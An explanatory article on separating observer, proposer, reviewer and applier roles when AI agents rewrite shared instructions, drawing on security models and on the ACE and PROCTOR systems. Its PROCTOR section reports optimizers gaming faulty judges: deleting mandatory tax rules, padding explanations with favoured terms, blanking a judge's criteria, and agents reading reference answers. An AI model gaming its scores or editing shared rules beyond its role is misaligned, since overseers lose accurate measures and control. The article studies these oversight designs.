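# Role Separation and Oversight in Multi-Agent AI Systems That Rewrite Shared Instructions

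## Shared instructions and how one model's error reaches every agent

A multi-agent AI system is a group of language-model agents that work on one body of tasks, often at the same time. The agents commonly start each task by reading the same text, such as a system prompt, a company policy, or a playbook of lessons from earlier work. In many systems, people write this text and the agents only read it, but other systems let the agents rewrite it so that a lesson one agent learns is available to all of them. Role separation means splitting the rewriting among several parties: one reads what happened, another drafts a new rule, and a third decides whether the rule takes effect. Designers separate these roles because a mistake in the shared text reaches every agent, just as a lesson does.

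A language model by itself only turns text into more text. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model together with an execution harness, the software that determines what the model can read, which actions it may take and where it stores its work. A model instance is one running copy of a model with its own context, the text it can read at that moment. Fifty instances can run on the same weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) without access to each other's work. The harness connects them by loading the same text into every context. Shared instructions are any such text that several agents read before they act.

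Suppose an online shop runs fifty support agents, and each reads this file before it answers a customer:

> Refund orders under $50 without asking a supervisor.
> Give delivery dates in the customer's time zone.
> If the payment service times out, wait for the order's status before charging again.

Suppose one agent runs into a timeout, decides that waiting is pointless and charges the card a second time. One customer has paid twice, and a refund fixes the mistake. But if the agent can also edit the shared file, it might change the last line to "If the payment service times out, charge again." The other forty-nine agents would then repeat the same mistake at every timeout, as would every new agent the shop starts, until somebody removes the line.

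The best measurements of what a wrong line does in such a file come from coding agents. Many software repositories have a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that lists how to build the project, how to test it and where things are. Agents read it at the start of each session. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied three real lines that had become outdated. One came from pyflow, a tool for analysing Python code, whose file still gave a test command for a folder that the developers had moved in July 2026. The researchers had two models fix small bugs with each line left stale, corrected or deleted, in 732 runs. Agents ran the stale test command in 78 of the 80 runs that included it. One of the models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, made about a third more tool calls with the stale command than with the corrected one, or roughly two more per run. In 19 of its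 40 runs with the stale command, its first check of the fix ran no tests. The agents worked around the problem within a few calls and fixed the bug in nearly every run, but none of them repaired the file.

People had let these instructions go out of date, so the experiment tests the effects of a bad instruction already in force and does not measure how likely a model is to write one. The harm also depended heavily on the task. Agents followed an outdated procedure for adding a component in about two thirds of the runs, but they never went to an outdated code location because their tasks did not require it. The researchers could not detect any extra effort in either case.

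Agents defer to a written instruction that the repository contradicts partly because of where the instruction appears. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the instruction file as "authoritative by placement", and *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents follow a written rule over contrary code even when they recognise the conflict. This deference can make a bad rule worse than no rule. In an experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues, summarised by Mehtiyev and colleagues, agents chose the better implementation in every scored decision when a written standard agreed with the code, in 33% of decisions when there was no standard, and in none when the standard prescribed the poorer practice.

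*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a survey of 99 practitioners who said they changed rules mainly to correct AI errors, usually by adding another prohibition. When agents change rules for the same reason, they base the new rules on their own diagnoses of their failures, and a wrong diagnosis can become a rule as easily as a correct one.

### Who may do what

Changing shared instructions involves four rights. The right to observe covers reading transcripts (the records of what agents did) or results, and reporting on them. The right to propose covers drafting a change, and the right to review covers judging a draft. The right to apply covers writing the change into the shared instructions, so that the next agent to start reads the new text. The table gives each role only the rights it needs.

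| Role | Observe | Propose | Review | Apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker: does the tasks | Own task only | No | No | No |
| Observer: reports on transcripts or results | Yes | No | No | No |
| Proposer: drafts a change | Reports, sometimes transcripts | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer: a model instance or a person | The draft and its evidence | No | Yes | No |
| Gate: the procedure that accepts or rejects | Test results | No | Final verdict | No |
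| Applier: writes to the shared instructions | No | No | No | Accepted changes only |

The gate is a procedure that may combine fixed checks on the draft's form, a reviewer's verdict, and a trial on tasks that the proposer has never seen. The applier can be a dozen lines of ordinary code that don't call a model. In the shop, one agent held every right in the table. If it had been only a worker, its opinion about timeouts would have stayed in its own transcript. If it had been only a proposer, "charge again" would have stayed in a queue as a draft until a gate accepted it. Actual designs merge some of these roles, usually to save money or time, and differ mostly in which ones they merge.

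### Roles set by a prompt and roles set by permissions

A designer can make an instance an observer by writing in its prompt, "You report on transcripts. Do not edit the shared file." The instance can still edit the file, so this works only if it follows the instruction. The designer can instead remove its ability to edit. *Context Engineering* (Vishnyakova, 2026) explains that a model using a tool only produces a description of the call, and software outside the model carries it out. That software can reject the observer's requests to edit the shared file.

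A role set by a prompt can fail simply because a session is long. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* mentions a finding by McMillan that adherence to instructions drops as a session goes on, and observers tend to have long sessions because their job is to read transcripts. If "do not edit" is written in the shared instructions, anyone who can edit them can also remove that rule. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, a small pre-registered test of coding agents, Dhuri (2026) found that a written rules file worked only as advice. Agents sent forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps, and a filter outside the model blocked all of those requests.

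In commercial products, a single setting can enforce role separation. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes stores of text that several agents share under different access rights. For example, a company-wide store might be read-only, while each user's own store allows reading and writing. According to Anthropic's *에이전트 메모리 사용*, the Korean version of its developer documentation, an agent attached to a store gets both read and write access unless the developer sets it to read-only, so a team that doesn't consider roles will give every agent write access.

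### How many tasks a bad rule spoils

A simple formula helps to keep the safeguards apart. It is an illustration, with no data behind it:

expected spoiled tasks = a × N × r × q × t

Here, *a* is the chance that the system accepts a bad rule once someone has drafted it, *N* is the number of agents that read it, *r* is the number of tasks each agent does per day, *q* is the share of those tasks that the rule affects, and *t* is the number of days until someone removes it.

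In the shop example, 50 agents each handle 20 tasks a day, 10% of the tasks run into a timeout, and three days pass before anyone notices the bad line. With no gate, a is 1, so the line spoils 1 × 50 × 20 × 0.1 × 3 = 300 tasks, whereas the same misjudgement in a single answer would spoil one.

A gate lowers a. If it catches four out of five such drafts, a falls to 0.2 and the expected number of spoiled tasks to 60. This is an average, and a draft that gets through the gate still spoils 300 tasks. Scope, the set of agents and tasks to which a change applies, affects N and q. If the shop lets only ten agents read the new line, the expected number is again 60, but 60 is also the most tasks this draft can spoil in three days. Monitoring lowers t if it comes with rollback, which restores the last accepted version. Cutting t from three days to half a day lowers the expected number from 300 to 50.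 With all three measures together, the expected number is 0.2 × 10 × 20 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 2.

Multiplying the factors like this treats them as independent, but a lower q also makes an error harder to catch. If timeouts occur in 10% of tasks, a gate that tries the new line on 20 randomly chosen tasks has about a 12% chance of never encountering one. If they occur in 1%, that chance is about 82%. The rarer problem also takes longer to notice afterwards. Over 30 days, a rule that affects 1% of tasks spoils 300 of them, as many as a rule that affects 10% spoils in three days.

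The factor t is the most concerning because the formula sets no limit on it. The three stale lines in the study by Mehtiyev and colleagues had survived 2, 13 and 4 later edits of their files. Agents that met a dead path worked around it and finished the job, so a monitor that counted failed tasks would have recorded almost nothing. Those runs cost more and some of their checks tested nothing, though "spoiled" is too strong a word for them. This kind of damage can continue for months.

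The formula also leaves out later tasks that go wrong when an agent that has read the bad rule passes its output to one that has not. Researchers have measured this kind of spread in separate experiments.

### The older rules from computer security

Security engineers were dividing rights over shared files among people and conventional programs long before language models existed. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles, two of which underlie the table of roles. Separation of privilege, which the paper credits to R. Needham, requires a lock to need two keys. If two parties hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to defeat the lock. The paper gives the example of a user who wants a file to change only when two people agree. Least privilege gives each program and user only the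 rights its job requires. This limits the damage from an error and shortens the list of programs to audit when something goes wrong.

Two of the less famous principles also apply to shared instructions. Least common mechanism means minimizing what all users depend on, since a mechanism that serves everyone has to satisfy everyone. A playbook that fifty agents read is such a mechanism, and applying the principle would mean narrowing its scope. Fail-safe defaults means that a party has no access until someone grants it, so a store that starts out writable violates this principle.

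Saltzer and Schroeder also point out that finding out whether a user named O'Hara can get at file X means checking whether he has access now, whether he can change the list of those who have access, whether he can change who may change that list, and so on. These further checks are easy to forget when assigning roles. An observer that has no right to write to the playbook but can edit the harness's configuration could give itself that right.

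The two-key rule and least privilege can both offer less protection when the parties are language models. The two-key rule depends on key holders failing independently, but two instances of one model may make the same mistake on the same evidence without any contact between them. Least privilege works best where a party's rights mark the limits of its influence. A conventional program cannot alter a file if it has no write access and passes nothing to the programs that do. An observer, however, always passes something on, because it writes prose that a proposer reads. A confident, mistaken report can shape the next rule even though the observer never touches the file.

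The flow of influence from one party to the next is the subject of Kenneth Biba's integrity model, which appeared in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. The model gives an integrity level, il, to every subject s (an active process) and every object o (a file or other store of data). Its best-known version, the strict integrity policy, has two rules about files:

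- s may observe o only if il(s) ≤ il(o)
- s may modify o only if il(o) ≤ il(s)

A process may not read material less trustworthy than itself or write to material more trustworthy than itself. A third rule stops a process from invoking another at a higher integrity level (il). When information passes along a chain in which each process reads one object and writes to the next, the first two rules ensure that il(next object) ≤ il(process) ≤ il(previous object) at every link, so the level can fall along the chain but never rise.

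In a multi-agent system, shared instructions belong at a high level because every agent acts on them. Transcripts belong at a low level because they contain customers' messages, web pages and the workers' own mistakes. Learning from transcripts moves information from the low level to the high one, so the strict policy rules it out. The MITRE report describes two looser policies. Under the low-water mark policy, a process may read anything, but its level drops to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. A proposer that has read a transcript could then draft a rule but could not write it into the shared file. This is the same split between proposer and applier. Under the ring policy, a process may read anything without its level dropping, but it must validate what it reads and still may not write to a higher level. The report also sketches a version that blocks nothing and labels each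 object with the lowest level of information that could have gone into it. In a playbook, these labels would record which rules trace back to untrusted text.

Biba's model assumes that some outside agency has established that each program does what its creator intended, and its policies then protect the program from corruption by others. The report leaves faults inside a program to formal verification, but nobody can formally verify a large language model in this way. The report also treats the right to execute a file as equivalent to the right to observe it, because a program obtains its instructions by reading them. For ordinary software, this matters only when the file contains code, but a language model may take any sentence it reads as an instruction, including one in a transcript. The ring policy requires each process to validate what it reads, so it relies on the judgement of the same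 model whose judgement is in doubt.

In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson argued that businesses worry less about who can read their accounts than about who can falsify them. They described two safeguards. The first lets users change protected data only through procedures certified to keep it valid. The second, separation of duty, forbids one person to carry out every step of a transaction. The clerk who orders goods does not also record their arrival and authorise the payment, and whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. Clark and Wilson also provide the upward path that Biba's strict policy lacks, because they allow outside data into the protected set through a certified procedure that either turns it into valid data or rejects it, as a gate on shared instructions does.

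Separation of duty among clerks works partly because fraud then requires people to agree to it, and each risks losing their job by proposing it. Two instances of a model can go wrong together without any agreement, and the risk of losing a job doesn't deter them. Certification is harder to carry over. Clark and Wilson want the procedure to behave correctly on every possible input, and an engineer can check a short bookkeeping routine to that standard. The engineer can also certify code that limits how long a patch is, which section of the playbook it changes and who submitted it. But checking the form of a patch can't establish whether "charge again" is a sound rule for timeouts, because that depends on the payment service.

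## ACE, where one model draws lessons and another writes them down

Fixed checks cover only a patch's form, so a system that learns from its own transcripts has to rely on a model's judgement somewhere. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes ACE, a system that divides that judgement among three roles. ACE keeps a playbook of short lessons that agents read before each task. A Generator does the tasks, a Reflector draws lessons from the transcripts, and a Curator turns the lessons into new entries, which ordinary code adds to the playbook.

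The Generator is therefore a worker, the Curator is a proposer, and the merging code is an applier. The Reflector is closest to an observer. ACE has no reviewer and no gate that tests an entry on tasks before agents start reading it.

### How a lesson enters the playbook

Each entry has an identifier, two counters and one small item of content, such as a strategy, a fact about the domain or a common mistake. The counters record how often the entry has been tagged "helpful" or "harmful".

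Suppose the online shop runs ACE, and a customer returns a $42 lamp after paying $30 by card and $12 in store credit. An invented lesson would travel like this:

1. The Generator reads the playbook, looks up the order and refunds $42 to the card. An automatic test of the finished task fails, because $12 should have gone back to store credit.
2. The Reflector reads the transcript and the test result, then fills in a form: what went wrong, why, what the agent should have done, and a "key insight" to remember. It reports that the agent took the amount from the order total and never opened the payment record. It can refine this analysis over several rounds.
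3. The Curator reads the reflection, the attempt and the current playbook. It finds nothing about split payments and returns an instruction to add an entry under "Refunds".
4. Code that calls no model gives the entry an identifier and appends it. A further step compares entries by their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and merges near-duplicates.

The playbook now contains this line:

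> [ref-00018] helpful=0 harmful=0 :: Before a refund, open the order's payment record and return to each payment method the amount it paid.

Every later Generator reads the entry. When one uses it and gets a refund right, the entry's "helpful" counter should rise to 1. Zhang and colleagues write that the Generator marks which entries were useful or misleading, but in their published prompts for financial tasks, the Generator only lists the entries it found relevant and the Reflector tags them.

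### How far the Reflector is an observer

The Reflector reports what happened and, as its form requires, states a strategy, formula or principle to remember, which is already most of a rule. The worked examples in the prompts suggest that this leaves the Curator little to do. In one of them, an agent guessed who somebody's roommates were from payment descriptions when it should have looked in the phone's contacts. The Reflector's sample insight and the Curator's sample entry both start with "Always resolve identities from the correct source app". Zhang and colleagues describe the new entries as candidates that the Reflector distils and the Curator integrates.

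The Reflector's tags also change the counters without passing through the Curator. Whether this matters depends on the implementation. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, ran a version of ACE in which the agents see the lessons without the counts. In the *AgentStream* (2026) version, the Generator sees both counters and is instructed to prefer entries with high "helpful" and low "harmful" counts. The Reflector can therefore strengthen an existing rule just by tagging it.

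The Curator could serve as a check on the Reflector, since it sees the attempt as well as the reflection. However, its prompt instructs it to look for insights that are new, specific and not redundant, not to check whether the diagnosis is correct. A Curator that follows this prompt will accept a false lesson if it is new and specific. So although ACE splits the work of writing a rule between two models, the Reflector largely decides what the rule will be. PROCTOR, a later system, separates diagnosis from drafting more strictly.

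### Context collapse and the case for patches

The merging step addresses a different danger, the loss of old lessons. Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier system by Suzgun and colleagues, has a model rewrite its entire memory at each update. Zhang and colleagues ran it on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps, such as email and payments. At step 60 the memory held 18,282 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model compressed the memory to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the same agent scored with no adaptation. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. They report one case, which doesn't establish how often it happens.

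ACE's Curator cannot cause this kind of loss, because its prompt allows it only to add entries. If it produces nonsense, the playbook gains a bad line and the earlier lessons stay unchanged. A developer who notices the bad line can delete it by its identifier. After a full rewrite, the developer would have to compare two versions of the whole file to find what was missing, and a complete rollback would also discard anything useful in the new version.

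This protection limits what a bad write can erase, but it does much less to limit how the write changes agents' behavior, because ACE gives the agent the whole playbook on every task. Some later systems reduce that exposure by keeping a separate playbook for each family of tasks.

Patches also don't prevent every loss of detail, because the Curator can drop details before the code merges anything. *Combee* (2026) gave the Curator many reflections in one call and found that it tended to keep generic entries, even though its prompt asked for specific ones.

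### Results on AppWorld and financial tasks

Zhang and colleagues used one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, for the Generator, the Reflector and the Curator so that a stronger Reflector could not pass its own knowledge to a weaker Generator. In the offline experiments, ACE built a playbook from training tasks, and the researchers then tested the playbook on new tasks. In the online experiments, the agent worked through the test tasks in order and updated the playbook after each one.

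AppWorld has an ordinary and a harder set of test tasks. For each set, the benchmark measures the share of tasks the agent completes and the share of scenarios (groups of related tasks) in which it completes every task. The table gives the average of these four scores. In FiNER, a model labels items in financial filings with one of 139 types, and in Formula, it calculates answers from financial concepts. "Labels" means the Reflector had access to reference answers while it learned; the agents did not have access to them during the test. GEPA is a prompt optimiser that writes many versions of a prompt and keeps the ones that score best.

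| Method | AppWorld | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.4 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| GEPA, offline, with labels | 46.4 | 73.5 | 71.5 |
| ACE, offline, with labels | 59.4 | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| ACE, offline, no labels | 57.2 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, online, no labels | 51.9 | 68.3 | 62.5 |
| ACE, online, no labels | 59.5 | 67.3 | 78.5 |

These are large gains for a method that doesn't change the model's weights. The online AppWorld comparison slightly overstates ACE's advantage, because the run that scored 59.5 began with a playbook built offline. Starting without one, ACE scored 56.1, still higher than Dynamic Cheatsheet. The size of the gain varies by task and model. On a medical diagnosis benchmark, ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1 from 75.2% to 90.2%, while on FiNER it raised Llama-3.3-70B only from 62.5% to 64.9%.

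### What the separate Reflector adds

Zhang and colleagues ran an ablation on AppWorld, in the offline setting with labels, removing parts of the system to see how much each contributes. The right-hand column averages the two scores for the ordinary test tasks, since they tested the version without patches only on those tasks.

| Version | All AppWorld tests | Ordinary tests only |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.4 | 53.3 |
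| ACE, no Reflector, one pass over the training tasks | 55.1 | 63.1 |
| ACE, with Reflector, one pass | 56.8 | 66.4 |
| Full ACE, several passes | 59.4 | 70.3 |
| ACE without patches | not tested | 56.9 |

Without the Reflector or repeated passes over the training tasks, ACE raised the overall average by 12.7 points over the unadapted agent. Adding the Reflector raised it by another 1.7 points, and going over the training tasks several times added 2.6, for a total of 17.0. On the harder tasks, however, the agent's completion rate fell from 55.9% to 54.9% when the researchers added the Reflector. Patches made a much bigger difference. Without them, ACE improved on the unadapted agent by 3.6 points on the ordinary tests, compared with 17.0 with them.

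No row removes only the Reflector from the full system, so its contribution when ACE makes several passes is unknown. The 1.7 points also combine the effects of two changes, because the Reflector adds both a separate role and several rounds of refinement. In another experiment on the ordinary tests, ACE averaged 61.3 with one round of reflection, 67.6 with five and 65.2 with ten. The one-round score is slightly below the 63.1 of the version with no Reflector. These scores come from different experiments and may not be comparable, but they leave open the possibility that extra rounds of reflection help more than separating the roles. Testing this would require one instance to both reflect and write, with the same number of rounds.

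Zhang and colleagues report only one score per version, so the 1.7-point difference could also be due to chance. Pham and colleagues built three ACE playbooks from the same tasks with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, changing only the order of the tasks and the random sampling of the agent's actions. On AppWorld, the agent scored 78.4 without a playbook and 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 with the three playbooks. DeepSeek-V3.1 is a far larger model and may well give steadier results, but a difference of 1.7 points between single runs is still weak evidence.

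These experiments all measure how well the agents perform, not whether a separate Reflector keeps errors from spreading. Testing that would require planting a wrong diagnosis and comparing how far it spreads with and without a separate Reflector. Using one model for all three roles gives little reason to expect that the split helps, because the Curator may find the Reflector's mistakes convincing. Zhang and colleagues tried other models as the Reflector on FiNER, leaving the Generator and Curator unchanged. Accuracy was 76.6% with the weaker GPT-OSS-120B and 78.5% with GPT-5.1, compared with 78.3% when DeepSeek-V3.1 filled all three roles. So ACE doesn't need an especially strong Reflector when labels are available, but the experiment doesn't show whether a Curator is better at catching errors made by a different model.

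### Learning without labels or execution signals

On AppWorld, ACE's offline average fell only from 59.4 to 57.2 when the Reflector had no reference answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small drop to the signals that running code provides. If an agent calls an app wrongly, it often gets an error message, which the Reflector can learn from.

A wrong label in a financial filing produces no error message, so ACE has little reliable feedback on FiNER when the correct labels are missing. Without labels, its offline gain over the unadapted model fell from 7.6 points to 0.4, and in the online setting it scored 67.3%, 3.4 points below the unadapted model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that spurious signals can pollute the playbook when neither labels nor reliable execution results are available. ACE did much better on Formula, scoring 83.0% offline without labels. Stronger models also improved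 the results without labels on FiNER. With GPT-5.1 in all three roles, offline ACE gained 4.7 points without labels and 7.5 with them.

For a shop, the lesson about the lamp is the favourable case because a test can compare the refund with the payment record. Judging whether an apology was too long or a delivery estimate too cautious is closer to FiNER without labels, but the Reflector will fill in its form even when no such test is available.

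### False lessons with no acceptance test

Suppose the refund to the card had returned a temporary error, and the Reflector concluded that cards reject refunds on orders paid partly with store credit. Its key insight might be "Refund such orders entirely to store credit." The Curator finds nothing similar in the playbook, so it proposes the entry and the code appends it. From then on, customers who place such orders get no money back on their cards, even if they paid mostly by card. No one tested the lesson on a second order, so *a*, the chance of accepting a bad draft in the formula for spoiled tasks, is close to 1.

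Zhang and colleagues tested a related danger by replacing the Reflector at regular intervals with one instructed to produce harmful reflections. On FiNER, with labels, accuracy was 78.3% with no harmful reflections, 77.0% with one every ten steps and 76.1% with one every five. It fell below the unadapted model's 70.7% only when every reflection was harmful, dropping to 66.7%. They take this as a sign that ACE tolerates a lot of noise. That seems fair for FiNER, where a bad entry about one of the 139 types mostly doesn't affect questions about the others. A false rule about something that happens in every task could do more damage, which the experiment didn't test.

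Pham and colleagues found such a rule that nobody had planted. Agents in AppWorld end each task by calling the function complete_task, and they should include an answer only if the task asks for one. In one playbook, ACE wrote that agents should "always pass a concrete, non-empty string literal as the answer argument." With rules like this in the prompt, the agent gave an answer on 69.0% of the tasks that expected none, compared with 37.5% without them. The Reflector, which saw only whether each task had passed or failed, tagged the rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. When Pham and colleagues gave the Reflector the result of every unit test, ACE wrote no such rule.

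The counters record the Reflector's opinion of each entry, and the Reflector never sees the same task attempted without that entry. A system could drop entries with poor records as a second safeguard, but this may miss harmful ones. Pham and colleagues found four settings in which the first playbook left agents more than 5 points worse off than no playbook. They cut each playbook to 40% of its length, keeping the entries with the most "helpful" tags, and in three of the four settings the shortened version was still that harmful. Across 81 groups of lessons, the rank correlation between the tags and the measured effect on success was only 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement.

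Patches did not limit this harm. The worst ACE playbook in these tests scored 69.6 points below no playbook, a much larger drop than the collapse Zhang and colleagues observed in Dynamic Cheatsheet. Pham and colleagues also tested Dynamic Cheatsheet, in eight settings that largely match their ACE settings. Average scores were 61.3 with its rewritten memories, 51.6 with ACE's playbooks, and 53.8 with no playbook. Most of the gap between the two methods comes from one AppWorld setting, the one where agents learned always to give an answer, so these averages hardly prove that rewriting is better.

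### Entries that stay for good

ACE can in principle remove a bad lesson deliberately, while a system that rewrites its memory may lose one by accident. Zhang and colleagues describe a refining step that prunes old or little-used entries when the playbook gets too long and can filter out entries tagged as harmful. They report that accuracy on FiNER stayed between 78.3% and 78.6% whether they limited the playbook to 10,000 or 100,000 tokens.

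Later users of ACE describe a simpler system. In *Counterfactual Distillation*, Ge, Fu and colleagues (2026) write that the current implementation only appends entries, without effective pruning or consolidation. They capped the playbook at 100 entries to keep it from growing too long. The version that Pham and colleagues ran merges near-duplicates but never removes a lesson. The restriction that stops the Curator from erasing good lessons also stops it from withdrawing bad ones, so *t* in the formula, the time until someone removes a bad rule, has no automatic limit.

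A long playbook can hurt or help, depending on the task. Pham and colleagues let ACE make up to ten passes over the training tasks. On AppWorld with unit-test results, agents based on the 27-billion-parameter model averaged 46.6 with the resulting playbooks and 78.4 with none. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, Gemma 31B averaged 87.8 with its long playbooks and 50.6 without.

*DeepEdu-F* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lets the Curator revise, merge and delete entries as well as add them. It reached 80.5% accuracy on Formula, compared with 70.0% for add-only ACE, and 59.7% on FiNER, compared with 53.6%. Its Reflector also saw earlier failures that the system had confirmed against reference answers, so the Curator's extra editing powers may not account for the whole gain. These powers also let a mistaken Curator destroy more, though an itemised deletion is easier to spot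 and reverse than a full rewrite.

### What an acceptance test would cost

ACE uses fewer tokens than GEPA partly because it doesn't test its changes on set-aside tasks. In a comparison on AppWorld, GEPA used 204 million input tokens and ACE used 39 million. GEPA used 139 million of its tokens to test candidate prompts on 57 set-aside tasks. The remaining 65 million were still more than ACE's total.

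Pham and colleagues built a test that works on playbooks ACE has already written. They sort the lessons into eight blocks by topic and run the agent on practice tasks, tossing a coin before each run to decide whether to include each block. The estimated effect of a block is then

effect = average success with the block − average success without it

The coin tosses make the two groups of runs comparable, and each run provides evidence about all eight blocks. Leaving out one block at a time would take 4.5 times as many runs for the same precision. The procedure keeps the blocks with a positive effect, up to 40% of the playbook's length. It shortens three playbooks this way, then tests the shortened versions, the full versions and no playbook on fresh practice runs, and gives the agents whichever scores best.

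Over eleven ACE settings, agents averaged 54.4 with no playbook, 51.2 with ACE's full playbook and 67.2 with the tested one. In its worst setting, the tested playbook scored 0.8 points below no playbook. A cruder test, which only chose between the three full playbooks and none, averaged 66.1, though in one setting it fell 5.4 points below no playbook. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from having some acceptance test, and that sorting good lessons from bad adds less.

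Both tests need practice tasks that resemble the real ones and have outcomes the system can score. They also apply to a playbook that has stopped growing. The shop's agents would add lessons while serving customers, a case that Pham and colleagues leave to future work.

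## PROCTOR, where no component both proposes and applies a change

Pham and colleagues test a playbook after it has stopped growing. PROCTOR, a system that improves an agent's prompt step by step, tests every change before it drafts the next one. It has four components. The Critic is the observer and diagnoses failures, the Optimizer is the proposer and drafts a patch, the Teacher is the reviewer and grades the draft, and the Orchestrator is both gate and applier, so it tests the patch and applies it. The worker is the agent whose prompt they are improving.

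*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) presents PROCTOR, Wahi's earlier system, as an example of separating detection from authority. A model may notice a problem, but fixed rules decide what happens to the patch. PROCTOR grew out of months of running automatic prompt optimizers on contract analysis, compliance review and code quality, during which the scores that steered the optimizers went wrong in eleven ways.

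### Optimising against a faulty judge

A program that improves a prompt needs a score to choose which changes to keep. For a task such as reviewing a contract, the score often comes from a judge, a language model that compares the agent's answer with a reference answer or a list of criteria. If the judge or the reference answer is wrong, the program can keep changes that make the agent worse.

In one case, the script that turned reviewers' comments into reference labels had a bug. It labelled a contract compliant unless it found a particular string, even when the reviewer had written that a clause broke the rules. One agreement lacked tax clauses that were mandatory in its jurisdiction. The agent correctly flagged the omission, but the judge followed the wrong label and counted this as a false alarm. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which raised the score but left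 the agent unable to do part of its job.

In another case the label was fine, but the judge favored explanations containing certain terms. The optimizer changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a stock passage full of those terms. Wahi reports that the share of explanations the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in identifying defects stayed the same.

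Ordinary code can cause the same trouble. While an early version of the system was tuning a judge that rated code on a five-point scale, the optimizer replaced the judge's entire list of criteria with a placeholder. The judge then produced text that the scoring program could not read, so the program silently entered a 3 for every rating. Human scores tended to be closer to 3 than to the 4s and 5s that the original judge often gave. The mean absolute error (the average distance from the reference scores) therefore fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the selection step promoted the prompt with the placeholder.

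In some early tests, the agents could also access reference answers. Runs that used these answers scored 100% on a suite of 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% for runs without access.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, uses the term reward overoptimization for cases in which the score continues to improve while the quality of the work levels off and then declines. Wahi's later paper includes a small invented example that makes the mechanism easy to follow. A system can give five possible answers. The best has a true quality of 0.9 and comes up 16% of the time. A poor one, with a quality of 0.1, comes up only once in 200 attempts, but a flawed scorer rates it highest. The system draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The example's numbers give these averages:

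| Answers drawn | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The system mostly finds good answers with ten draws, but with a thousand it nearly always finds the one that the scorer overrates. A prompt optimizer that tries a few dozen drafts might never draw such a rare answer. But if the scorer overrates the most common answer, which is worthless in this example, drawing just two answers lowers the true quality from 0.31 to 0.18.

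Wahi points out that a scorer that adds the same amount to every answer's score still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing by its scores works as well as choosing by true quality. A lenient scorer is a danger only if it is more lenient towards some kinds of bad work than others.

It is less clear how often real prompt optimizers follow their evaluators' mistakes. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave an optimizer wrong reference answers to science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic problems. They found no significant drop in test accuracy compared with training on correct answers. They attribute this to the optimizer learning mostly general advice, such as to reason step by step or keep answers short, and rarely anything from a particular question.

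This is evidence against the idea that an optimizer always amplifies errors in its score. In the puzzles and the arithmetic, the wrong answers were random, so no short instruction could have reproduced them, whereas the optimizer could match the faulty tax label by deleting a few rules. But in the science questions, the wrong answer was the option after the correct one. An instruction could easily have captured that pattern, and accuracy still did not fall significantly. The tax incident proves that an optimizer can turn a bad label into a bad prompt, but we can't infer from it how common this is.

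A faulty judge can also disable a system's means of recovery. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How a Biased Judge Silently Disables Skill Retirement in Self-Evolving Agents*, studied agents that drop a stored skill after detecting that it failed. They found that a biased judge can prevent this, because the system never detects the failures. Rollback also depends on an accurate score.

PROCTOR's developer tried to improve the code-quality judge. Through four rounds of changes to its instructions, the judge's exact agreement with the reference scores on 54 repositories stayed between 42.6% and 46.3%, no better than the initial 46.3%. Making the judge give its reasons before its score raised agreement to 51.9%, only three more repositories than at the start. A model had supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54 repositories.

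In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) search for combinations of small defect detectors that agree with a set of ten reference items. PROCTOR instead keeps its judges roughly as they are but removes their authority to make the final decision.

### What each component receives and which rights it lacks

| Component | Receives | Produces | Lacks the right to |
|---|---|---|---|
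| Critic | Failed training cases | A diagnosis | Write prompt text, run tests, apply changes |
| Optimizer | The diagnosis and the current prompt | A patch | Run tests, apply changes |
| Teacher | The patch and its context | A verdict with reasons | Apply changes, overrule a fixed check |
| Orchestrator | The patch, the verdict and all test scores | An updated or restored prompt, and a scorecard | Draft changes |

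PROCTOR's Critic is not allowed to write prompt text. This is its clearest difference from ACE's Reflector, whose report already contains most of a rule. The Critic can report that an agent took a refund amount from the order total and ignored how the customer had paid, but the Optimizer must work out what rule would help. This lets a second instance think about the problem, but it doesn't protect against a false diagnosis. If the Critic wrongly reports that cards reject refunds on split payments, the Optimizer cannot run a test to find the error.

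The harness enforces these limits, so they don't depend on the three subagents following instructions. It turns off the subagents' ability to write files, connect to outside services or start other agents. The subagents can't see the file system either, so they work only with the text the Orchestrator passes to them.

The Orchestrator could write anything to the prompt, so only its own procedure keeps it from drafting changes. An engineer can inspect that procedure if it is ordinary code, but if a model carries it out, the separation between proposing and applying changes depends on that model following its instructions.

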